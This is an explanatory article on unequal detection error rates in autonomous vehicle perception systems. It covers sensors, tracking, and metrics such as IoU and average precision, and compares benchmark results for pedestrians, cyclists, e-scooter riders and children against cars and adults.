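# Unequal Error Rates Across Kinds of Road User in Autonomous Vehicle Perception

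## How does a self-driving car detect people and vehicles, and how are its errors counted?

An automated vehicle's perception system is the software that finds nearby cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The system sometimes misses people who are there or reports objects that are not. These errors are more common for some kinds of road user than for others. Researchers have compared error rates for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, for adults and children, and for people with lighter and darker skin. The gaps they report vary considerably in size and in how well the evidence supports them. Much of the concern is for vulnerable road users, meaning anyone on the road without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, and people using wheelchairs or e-scooters.

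### From the sensor to the brake

A driverless car can detect people and vehicles with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record edges, colour and light, which is usually enough to tell a person from a signpost, but a flat image is a poor guide to distance. Lidar measures distance and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, report that lidar gives highly accurate positions but sparse data, with a typical range of 50 to 150 metres. By their account, radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures an object's speed directly, from the change in frequency of a wave that bounces off it, but its data are even sparser than lidar's and its positions less precise.

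Laser points become sparse at a distance. On the cars that Caesar and colleagues used, an object 3 metres away could collect up to 12,000 laser points, and an object 80 metres away no more than about 100. A pedestrian is much smaller than a truck, so will usually collect fewer points at the same distance.

Weather and darkness affect each type of sensor differently. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for ordinary car cameras. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night, and radar performs better than the other two in rain and snow. Waymo's (2024) sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars and covers up to 500 metres, well beyond the 2019 ranges. Tesla relies on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

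A detector is a trained model that turns the sensor data into a list of objects. For each object it outputs a box, a class name such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A three-dimensional box is described by seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction the object faces. Detectors that work on single camera images draw a flat rectangle instead. The confidence score ranks the detector's guesses, but a score of 0.8 does not by itself mean that 80% of such boxes are correct.

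The system then links each object's boxes from one moment to the next to form a track. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple example of a tracker. It ignores any detection with a score below 0.2. It estimates each known object's current position, assuming steady speed, and pairs that estimate with a new box if the two overlap enough. Each track has a running score between 0 and 3. The tracker adds the detection's confidence to this score when there is a match and subtracts 0.3 for each frame without one. A track starts as "pending", becomes "live" once its score is high enough for the tracker to report it, and ends as "dead".

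This arithmetic favours people whom the detector scores highly. Four frames at 0.9 fill the running score to its ceiling, and at ten frames a second it then takes a second of misses to empty it. Someone whose boxes score 0.25 and drop out every other frame gains 0.25 in one frame and loses 0.3 in the next, so their score never builds up. Commercial trackers are presumably more elaborate, but any tracker needs a rule for how much weight to give intermittent detections.

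Once the system is tracking the woman, prediction software estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out a design in which one component fuses the camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, and a second predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate onboard layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a backstop for paths that risk a collision.

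Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) write in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that "an undetected pedestrian is a pedestrian the planner will not brake for." That may be a little too strong for Waymo's design, where the fusion component also sends the planner learned numerical summaries of the scene, so a person missing from the list of objects could still leave some trace. It is a fair description of a system whose planner receives only the list.

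Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have moved away from explicit lists of objects and are building "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast with Waymo is smaller than the marketing suggests, since Waymo also trains its components together. But Waymo's engineers can still count detection errors by comparing the objects that the fusion component outputs with the objects really in the scene. Testers cannot do this with a network that does not output objects.

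### Driverless cars, driver assistance and emergency braking

Evidence about detection comes from three kinds of system, and a missed pedestrian means something different in each. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorts them by who is responsible for driving. At Level 4 in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, which includes Waymo's taxis, the system drives within a limited service area and needs no human driver. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and remains fully responsible. According to NHTSA, every vehicle now on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention.

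Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does far less. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* defines it as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly. The pedestrian version does this for people in the vehicle's path. NHTSA places such momentary interventions at Level 0. A car with driver assistance may have AEB as a separate feature, but ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) explains that at Levels 3 to 5, avoiding crashes is part of the driving system's function.

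Automatic emergency braking backs up a human driver, so if it misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop in time. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct such an error.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need to know what was really there. Human annotators draw a box around every road user in recorded images or lidar data. A program then compares the detector's boxes with theirs.

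Agreement is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* and count a person as found if the IoU is above 0.5. This threshold is hard to meet for small objects. Sun and colleagues use a standard pedestrian box 0.9 metres long, and a box of exactly the right size placed 30 centimetres too far along that side has an IoU of only 0.5. Benchmarks set different thresholds for different classes, and some, such as nuScenes, match boxes by the distance between their centres instead.

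Every comparison ends in one of three outcomes:

- A **true positive** is a detection that matches a real road user.
- A **false positive** is a detection that matches nothing.
- A **miss**, or false negative, is a real road user with no matching detection.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, calculated as true positives divided by all detections. Recall is the share of real road users that the detector finds, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and misses. The miss rate is one minus recall. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, its recall is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. Mistaking lampposts for people would lower its precision but change neither of these figures.

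Both missed detections and false positives matter. A false positive can make a car brake hard unnecessarily, so NHTSA's standard for emergency braking includes a test for false activation as well as tests for collisions. Developers trade one error against the other by adjusting the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection.

On a street with ten pedestrians, a detector might output twelve boxes. Eight are right, with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.28. Four are wrong, with scores of 0.80, 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15. The detector outputs no box at any score for the other two pedestrians.

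| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Pedestrians found | False positives | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 78% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 73% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 20% |

As the threshold drops, recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, but it can rise when the next box on the list is correct. The same detector can have a miss rate of 70% or 20% depending on where its developers set the threshold, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

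The choice of threshold can also affect some road users more than others. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291. Average precision, a summary score explained below, rose by 0.067 for pedestrians and 0.010 for cars. Their detector gave small objects lower scores, so the 0.5 threshold had discarded correct detections of people more often than those of cars.

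Average precision (AP) gets round the choice of threshold by covering all of them. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. In the version Sun and colleagues use, each level of recall takes the best precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one:

AP = ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

Here p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. With ten pedestrians, each one found raises recall by a tenth, so the integral becomes an average of ten numbers. The first four pedestrians contribute 1.00 each, the next two 0.86 each, the seventh 0.78 and the eighth 0.73. The two the detector never finds contribute 0. The AP is 0.72, which some papers write as 72.

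Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted average of AP over the classes a benchmark counts, so it can be high even when AP for one class is low. The nuScenes benchmark averages over ten classes and four matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A car in traffic runs at a confidence threshold chosen by its makers, so neither AP nor mAP gives its miss rate.

### Percentage points and ratios

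The miss-rate gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates in percentage points. Li and colleagues call it the equal opportunity difference, a term from algorithmic fairness research. Averaged over their eight detectors, the miss rate was 23.75% for adults and 43.89% for children, a gap of 20.14 points.

The same two miss rates can be compared in other ways, which give different figures for the same gap. Dividing 43.89 by 23.75 gives 1.85, so the detectors missed children 85% more often than adults. They found 76.25% of adults and 56.11% of children, so they were 36% more likely to find an adult than a child.

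Press coverage confused percentages with percentage points. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which was based on an earlier version of the paper, described accuracy for adults as "almost 20% higher", but the gap was in percentage points. MobileSyrup (2023) then reported that the systems were "20 percent more likely to accurately detect adults than children". Given the adult figure above, that would mean the detectors missed about 36% of children, when they missed 44%. The confusion is easy to make because the paper's abstract also writes the gap with only a per cent sign.

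Neither the gap between two miss rates nor their ratio is enough alone. Faster RCNN, one of the eight detectors, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children. Its gap of 20.82 percentage points is almost the same as the average gap, yet it missed children about five times as often as adults. Readers can work out both the gap and the ratio from the two miss rates, but headlines rarely give both rates.

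### Public datasets and private detectors

Most published error rates come from a handful of public collections of recorded driving:

- **KITTI** (2012) holds about an hour and a half of daytime driving in Karlsruhe, Germany, with cameras and lidar.
- **BDD100K** (2017) has 100,000 annotated camera frames from US cities, by day and by night.
- **CityPersons** is a set of daytime street images from Germany, widely used for testing pedestrian detectors.
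- **EuroCity Persons** covers pedestrians in European cities by day and by night; Li and colleagues tested on 4,553 of its images.
- **nuScenes** (2019) consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with cameras, lidar and radar.
- **The Waymo Open Dataset** (2019) consists of 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with cameras and lidar.

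Companies do not publish the error rates of the detectors in their own cars, so nearly all the evidence on unequal detection comes from running publicly available research models on datasets like these. All eight detectors in the study by Li and colleagues are publicly available research models.

These results give some reason to expect the same problems in carmakers' own systems, but not enough to be sure of them. Jie Zhang, one of the paper's authors, told reporters that "we can be quite sure" the problems are shared, because carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems. According to the paper, Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has used detectors from the YOLO family, and one of the eight detectors tested, YOLOX, extends that family. But all eight use only camera images, and lidar makes a real difference to where a system places an object. When Deniz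 and Koçyiğit kept the image detections fixed and changed only the source of depth, mAP was 0.183 with depth estimated from the images and 0.298 with depth from lidar. Their experiment did not test whether better depth also narrows the gap between children and adults.

The training data also differ in size by several orders of magnitude. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them Waymo staff, trained a detector on 50 million examples drawn from 169,000 hours of the company's driving. nuScenes has 5.5 hours in total. *STELLAR* reports AP for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on the public Waymo Open Dataset. For the company's own data, it plots only the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss combines all objects, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model detects children as reliably as vans.

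## Are pedestrians and cyclists detected less well than cars?

Whether detectors do worse on pedestrians and cyclists than on cars depends on the benchmark. On KITTI, they score far lower on pedestrians than on cars, and usually lower on cyclists too. On nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, many recent detectors score about as well on pedestrians as on cars, or slightly better. Cyclist scores now match car scores on Waymo, but bicycle scores are still lower than car scores in most nuScenes results. These scores are not miss rates, and the benchmarks' matching rules treat people and cars differently. When researchers apply one overlap threshold to both, or count how many of each a detector finds, detectors usually do better on cars.

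### Scores on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo

KITTI tests detection of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. According to *WinMamba* (2025), it has about 7,500 annotated training frames and sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their size, how much other objects hide them, and how much of them the edge of the image cuts off. A detected box must reach an IoU with the annotators' box of 0.7 for cars, but only 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo uses the same thresholds, while nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres.

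With FSDv2, a lidar-only detector design, pedestrians score about 38 points below cars on KITTI but 5 points above vehicles on Waymo. *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives its AP on KITTI's test set as 75.4 for cars and 37.7 for pedestrians. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists the same design at 79.8 for vehicles and 84.8 for pedestrians on Waymo.

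*Hyperbolic Distillation* (2026) reports a similar switch for HGC-Det, which combines lidar and cameras. Its score for pedestrians is 17 points lower than for cars on KITTI but 2 points higher on nuScenes. *MVAT* (Lahlali, Fournier Montgieux and colleagues, 2025) gives nuScenes and Waymo results for CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector. MPA3D, which Fu and colleagues published in May 2026, has the highest Waymo scores in the table below. It adds a ready-made 3D reconstruction of the surroundings to the lidar and camera data.

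| Benchmark | Detector | Car or vehicle AP | Pedestrian AP | Cyclist or bicycle AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, test set | FSDv2 | 75.4 | 37.7 | 59.1 |
| KITTI, validation set | HGC-Det | 85.2 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| nuScenes | HGC-Det | 88.2 | 90.3 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 84.8 | 85.3 | 42.8 |
| Waymo | CenterPoint | 79.0 | 76.6 | 68.2 |
| Waymo | FSDv2 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| Waymo | MPA3D | 85.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 |

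The KITTI figures are for moderate difficulty. The Waymo figures are for the easier of its two difficulty levels, which covers objects that have more than five laser points and that annotators did not mark as hard.

FSDv2 does much worse on KITTI's pedestrians than on Waymo's. The matching threshold cannot explain the gap, because both datasets use the same one. Training data probably explains some of the gap, since Waymo's training set has 798 scenes of about 200 frames each, roughly twenty times as many frames as KITTI's.

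Scores also depend on the test images. On KITTI's validation set, FSDv2 scored 53.0 for pedestrians, 15 points higher than on the test set. The same paper also reports results for an FSDv2 model trained on KITTI and tested on 500 Waymo frames, where it scored 73.8 for pedestrians and 68.8 for vehicles. This suggests that KITTI's pedestrians are unusually hard to detect, but 500 frames amount to only two or three Waymo scenes.

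Which class scores higher on Waymo can also depend on the scenes chosen. At the harder level, which includes objects with as little as one laser point, MPA3D scores 78.7 for vehicles and 81.2 for pedestrians on the full validation set. On the smaller subset that Fu and colleagues used to compare design choices, it scores 86.5 for vehicles and 80.5 for pedestrians. Scores can also differ between two versions of the same detector. Fu and colleagues list CenterPoint at 74.9 for cyclists, almost 7 points above the figure from Lahlali and colleagues. A gap of a few points between classes is therefore weak evidence that one is detected better than another.

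The improvement for cyclists is too large to dismiss this way. SECOND, an older lidar detector, scores 72.3 for vehicles and 60.6 for cyclists on Waymo. FSDv2 closed that gap before MPA3D, which also had the advantage of pre-training on 100 million of Waymo's own driving sequences.

On nuScenes, detectors score lower for bicycles than for cars. UniTR, SparseFusion and IS-Fusion, three of the detectors that *Hyperbolic Distillation* compares with HGC-Det, score between 52 and 60 for bicycles and about 88 for cars. Some detectors also do poorly on pedestrians. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a single network that detects road users and predicts their paths, scores 71.7 for cars, 43.3 for pedestrians and 32.5 for bicycles.

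Gaps are also wide for detectors that use a single camera. *LeAD-M3D* (2025) lists KITTI scores for one such detector, DD3D, of 16.3 for cars, 9.3 for pedestrians and 1.5 for cyclists. A newer detector, from *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026), scores 76.4, 36.3 and 28.9 for the same three classes on KITTI images, but under the different scoring rules of the Omni3D benchmark.

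A second camera seems to improve detection of cyclists most. At KITTI's easy level, the single-camera detector MonoFlex scores 9.4 for pedestrians and 4.2 for cyclists, while *StereoDETR* (2025), which compares the views from two cameras, scores 33.2 and 39.1. Lidar does not guarantee good results either. The fast lidar detector in *TriBand-BEV* (2026) is designed mainly for pedestrians, but it scores 40.8 for them and 56.6 for cars.

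### Looser matching rules for people

The lower IoU threshold for people exists because the same position error costs a small object far more overlap. Suppose a detector gets an object's size and direction right but places the box d metres too far to one side. Seen from above, if the object is w metres wide, then:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

The same 0.3-metre error lowers IoU more for a pedestrian than for a car. A car measuring 4.5 by 2 metres still has an IoU of 0.74, which passes its threshold of 0.7. A pedestrian measuring 0.8 by 0.8 metres has an IoU of 0.45, which fails even the looser threshold of 0.5.

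Rearranging the formula gives the largest sideways error that a threshold t allows, which is w(1 − t)/(1 + t).

| Object | IoU threshold | Largest sideways error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 2 m wide | 0.7 (standard) | 35 cm |
| Car, 2 m wide | 0.5 | 67 cm |
| Pedestrian, 0.8 m wide | 0.5 (standard) | 27 cm |
| Pedestrian, 0.8 m wide | 0.7 | 14 cm |

The standard rule still allows fewer centimetres of position error on the ground for a pedestrian than for a car. For these errors, the looser pedestrian threshold therefore only partly corrects an artefact of the measure.

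The lower IoU threshold for pedestrians is more forgiving of some other errors. The average pedestrian in nuScenes is 1.77 metres tall and the average car 1.73, according to Deniz and Koçyiğit. A box placed 40 centimetres too high therefore has an IoU a little above 0.6 in both cases, which counts as correct for the pedestrian and as a miss for the car. Such a vertical error probably matters little for braking.

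An error in direction could matter more, because the way a person faces is a clue to whether they are about to cross. Such an error barely changes IoU for pedestrians, because their boxes are close to square and turning a square box by 90 degrees leaves its outline unchanged. Waymo also publishes a version of AP that accounts for direction. MPA3D scores 3 points lower on it for pedestrians and half a point lower for vehicles, which puts vehicles slightly ahead.

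*PALIN* (2026), which pairs lidar with near-infrared images, shows how much the threshold matters. It gives results for cars at IoU thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, and for smaller road users at 0.5 and 0.25. These are the scores of one of its detectors, CMambaFusion:

| Class | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 79.5 | 93.2 | – |
| Pedestrian | – | 56.8 | 75.0 |
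| Cyclist | – | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Scooter | – | 56.5 | 64.8 |

At the usual overlap thresholds, average precision (AP) is 23 points lower for pedestrians than for cars. The gap grows to 36 points when the threshold is 0.5 for both. But pedestrian AP rises by 18 points when the threshold drops to 0.25, so many of the pedestrians counted as missed at 0.5 do have a predicted box nearby. A box 40 centimetres out of place is a much smaller problem for a planner than a missing box.

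The nuScenes rule, based on the distance between centres, favours small objects because it uses the same four limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres, for every class. Laser points fall on the side of a car that faces the sensor, so a detector can easily place the centre of a 4.6-metre car a metre too close. This is less of a problem for pedestrians, whose visible side is never far from their centre. The 4-metre limit is also very loose for pedestrians, since a box on the pavement can count as a correct detection of a person standing 4 metres away in the road.

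Deniz and Koçyiğit's results show that AP can differ widely from the share of people found. Their system looks for objects in camera images, then uses lidar to place boxes around them. In the images, it found and correctly classified 90.6% of cars and 77.1% of pedestrians, giving miss rates of 9.4% and 22.9%, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. Yet its AP on nuScenes was 37.1 for cars and 63.7 for pedestrians, because it placed the boxes around cars so poorly. Detectors trained on nuScenes place cars far better, so the reversal would be less extreme for them, but similar AP for cars and pedestrians still does not mean similar miss rates.

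The benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest cases, so a detector can miss them without affecting its score. nuScenes counts cars up to 50 metres away, but pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles only up to 40. It also excludes objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, which removes about 8% of the pedestrians and 11% of the cars within range. Waymo's harder level also requires at least one laser point on each object.

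### Why people are harder to detect

Small size is the best-documented reason. StereoDETR attributes the difficulty of detecting pedestrians to their smaller size and less distinctive features. Many lidar detectors divide the ground into a grid, and MPA3D's cells are 20 centimetres wide. A car measuring 4.5 by 2 metres covers about 225 cells, while a pedestrian covers about 16.

A forward-facing camera captures a person's full height, so adding images should help most with people. The KITTI results in *Hyperbolic Distillation* fit this. HGC-Det scores 12 points higher than PV-RCNN, which uses lidar alone, for pedestrians, but only 1 point higher for cars. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the cameras may not account for all the improvement.

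Distance makes the problem worse. Deniz and Koçyiğit's system placed a box within 4 metres of 94% of objects less than 15 metres away, but only 55% of those more than 30 metres away.

**Changing shape** probably also makes people harder to detect, though its effect is hard to separate from that of size. A walking person's outline changes with every step, while a car's stays the same. Lahlali and colleagues describe pedestrians as a non-rigid class and suggest that better motion modelling might help with them. They generated training labels automatically by combining laser points from several moments. When they trained CenterPoint on these labels instead of human ones, its average precision on nuScenes fell by 2.5 points for cars, 8.4 for pedestrians and 14.3 for bicycles. On Waymo, it fell by a similar amount for all three classes, between 7 and 9 points.

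Crowding causes a problem for pedestrian detection that rarely arises with cars. Detectors often produce several boxes for one object, and software then deletes any box too close to a higher-scoring one. Deniz and Koçyiğit delete vehicle boxes within 2 metres of each other, but had to use half a metre for pedestrians because people stand much closer together than cars can park. Too large a radius removes one of two people walking side by side, while too small a radius counts one person twice. The per-class scores do not show how often either error happens.

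A shortage of examples affects cyclists more than pedestrians. Cars make up 42% of the annotations in nuScenes and bicycles 1%, and *Li-ViP3D++* attributes most of the differences between its classes to this imbalance. But the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuScenes validation set has about as many motorcycles as bicycles within range (2,009 and 2,060), yet HGC-Det scores 83.2 for motorcycles and 60.2 for bicycles. This gap may be partly because nuScenes counts parked bicycles as well as ridden ones.

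Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, used lidar data from a bicycle in Munich to test four detectors trained on nuScenes. The best, VoxelNeXt, scored 79.3 for vehicles, 51.8 for pedestrians and 59.5 for cyclists. Retraining it on 941 automatically labelled frames from the same bicycle raised the scores to 83.5 for vehicles, 70.5 for pedestrians and 77.7 for cyclists.

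A small amount of imperfectly labelled data therefore closed more than half of the gap between vehicles and pedestrians. Training on the new frames also helped the detectors handle a low, unfamiliar viewpoint, from which they had often misidentified poles and plants as people. The experiment cannot separate that benefit from the effect of training on more pedestrians and cyclists. Its test set is also small, with 86 frames from three scenes.

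**Confusion between classes** is a particular problem for people on two wheels. From a distance or from behind, a cyclist looks much like a pedestrian. If a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the benchmark records a missed cyclist and a false pedestrian, even though the detector did find a person. The wrong label still matters, because software that predicts movement at walking pace will misjudge where the cyclist will be in two seconds.

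### Detectors that take class names as text

Most detectors can report only the classes they learned in training. An open-vocabulary detector, such as Deniz and Koçyiğit's, instead takes the names of objects as text, so its users can search for "ambulance" or "stroller" without labelling thousands of examples. Such detectors have been especially poor at finding cyclists.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions*, report a cyclist AP of 27.7 on the Waymo dataset, up from 4.6 for the best earlier method. They attribute the earlier failures to cyclists being rare and similar to pedestrians. Their detector learns to name objects partly from descriptions that a language model writes for each one.

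The cyclist score of 27.7 is still far below MPA3D's 84.9 at Waymo's harder level, but the two figures come from different tests. Huang and colleagues trained their detector without human labels. They measured overlap from above, required an IoU of only 0.4 for every class, and covered an area 160 metres square around the car. Their detector scored 38.1 for vehicles and 27.4 for pedestrians, so it now detects cyclists about as well as pedestrians. In a smaller area of 100 by 40 metres, it scored 63.7 for vehicles, 36.0 for pedestrians and 42.3 for cyclists. With the same threshold for every class, vehicles scored clearly higher in both areas.

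Huang and colleagues' detector still has trouble naming some kinds of road user. In a separate test on nuScenes, they trained it on human-drawn boxes without class names. It scored 71.2 for cars and 70.0 for pedestrians, but 37.6 for motorcycles and 19.5 for bicycles.

### Motorcyclists, e-scooter riders and wheelchair users

KITTI and Waymo have no separate score for motorcyclists, so most of the evidence on them comes from nuScenes. On nuScenes, CenterPoint scores 57.2 for motorcycles and HGC-Det scores 83.2, and both score lower on motorcycles than on cars but higher than on bicycles. Deniz and Koçyiğit's system detected 82.8% of motorcycles in the camera images but classified only 70.1% correctly, because it often confused one kind of two-wheeler with another.

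E-scooter riders are easy to mistake for pedestrians from a distance, although they travel at about the speed of a cyclist. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) presents a dataset for telling them apart. The researchers recorded its 8,706 images in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a year while walking, cycling and riding an e-scooter. Annotators marked 17,032 pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists and 5,091 e-scooter riders, as well as parked bicycles and e-scooters.

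Rasch and Pai then trained three detectors on the images. The table gives the results for the best one, RF-DETR, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Small" means an area of less than 96 by 96 pixels.

| Class | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43.8 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| Cyclist | 33.2 | 72.5 | 93.2 | 81.3 |
| E-scooter rider | 49.9 | 81.6 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
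| Parked bicycle | 23.3 | 41.1 | 81.8 | 59.7 |
| Parked e-scooter | 22.6 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 70.2 |

E-scooter riders had the highest scores at every size, and they also had the highest overall scores with the other two detectors. The researchers had chosen images partly to balance the classes, so e-scooter riders were about as common as cyclists. This suggests that detectors can recognise e-scooter riders well given enough training examples, but it does not show that they do so when trained on ordinary driving data, where e-scooter riders are much rarer.

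Size explains much of the low overall score for pedestrians, because many were small figures in the background. Among small objects, RF-DETR did better on pedestrians than on cyclists. Human annotators also disagreed more about pedestrians. Two annotators' boxes for the same small pedestrian had an average IoU of 0.86, so even a detector as good as a person would often fail at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95.

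MicroVision has no car class, so it cannot show whether e-scooter riders are detected better or worse than cars. Its cameras were at most 1.5 metres above the ground, often on cycle paths and pavements, and most of the images were taken in daytime and good weather. Rasch and Pai left out mopeds and large cargo bikes because these vehicles were too rare.

None of these four datasets has a separate score for wheelchair users. MicroVision defines a pedestrian as someone walking or sitting who is not on a vehicle, so it is unclear whether a person in a wheelchair counts. Where a dataset includes wheelchair users among its pedestrians, they are too few to affect the average much. MPA3D's score of 87.1 for pedestrians therefore does not show how often it misses someone in a wheelchair.

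## Are children missed more often than adults?

Published tests have found that camera-based detectors miss children more often than adults. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children nearly twice as often on average. Children's smaller size in the image probably explains much of the gap, but the researchers did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. There is far less evidence about the detectors in commercial cars.

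### Early evidence from street photographs

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in the test images of the INRIA Person Dataset, a set of urban photographs, as children or adults. Brandão then used public results for 33 detectors on these images to calculate each one's miss rates for children and adults. Twenty-seven of the 33 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with miss rates below 30%. For these 24, the gap averaged 7 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was 1.4 times the rate for adults.

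These results rest on only about 41 children, 7% of the 589 people in the test set. Missing one more child raises the miss rate for children by more than 2 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points amounts to about three children. Across all 33 detectors the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but every detector was tested on the same children, and many could have missed the same few because of awkward poses.

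Brandão also points out that the photographs did not come from driving and that only one person labelled them. Most of the detectors used older methods, in which engineers chose the image features by hand. The two deep networks had a wider gap, 11 points, but two detectors are too few to show a trend.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li and colleagues used deep-learning detectors and a much larger sample of 8,311 street images. The sample consisted of 1,525 images from CityPersons, 2,233 from BDD100K, and 2,427 daytime and 2,126 night-time images from EuroCity Persons, which they treated as two datasets.

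The researchers labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, because age is hard to judge otherwise. Two annotators independently marked each person as a child or an adult from physical appearance, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.93 on the four datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The final sample had 19,524 adults and 591 children. CityPersons supplied 233 of the children and the night-time images only 68.

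The researchers then ran eight pretrained detectors on the images. Four were general detectors, which also find objects such as cars and traffic lights, and four were designed for pedestrians. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

To check whether chance could explain a gap, they used a two-proportion z-test:

z = (m_c − m_a) / √[ m(1 − m)(1/n_c + 1/n_a) ]

Here m_c and m_a are the miss rates for children and adults, m is the miss rate for both groups combined, and n_c and n_a are the numbers of children and adults. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level the researchers chose. Faster RCNN missed 154 of the 591 children and about 1,020 of the 19,524 adults, which gives a z of about 21. Even CSP, the detector with the smallest gap, has a z of about 6.

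The test treats every child as an independent case, but children often walk together and share the same lighting and background. The gaps are large enough to remain significant despite this. If the 591 children amounted to only a quarter as many independent cases, the z for CSP would still be above 3.

Children had a higher miss rate than adults in all 32 pairings of a detector with a dataset, and the difference was significant in 30. By contrast, the average gap between people with lighter and darker skin was less than half a percentage point.

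| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
| Faster RCNN | General | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade RCNN | General | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
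| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |

The general detectors missed about 9% of adults and 35% of children on average, and the pedestrian detectors missed about 38% and 53%. The overall averages of 23.75% for adults and 43.89% for children describe none of these detectors well. No detector had an adult miss rate between 15% and 33%, the range that contains the adult average.

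The confidence threshold may partly explain why detectors designed for pedestrians missed so many adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same designs on 194,909 pedestrians from European cities. ALFNet's miss rate was 7% with every box kept and 61% with only boxes scoring at least 0.75. For the paper's version of Cascade RCNN, the same change raised the miss rate only from 1% to 11%. The ranking of detectors and the gap between children and adults could therefore be quite different at another threshold.

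A detector with a small gap can still miss more children than one with a larger gap. CSP has the smallest gap in the table but missed half of the children, while Faster RCNN missed about a quarter. Brandão found a similar case among the older detectors. The most accurate one missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it found more children than the next-best detector.

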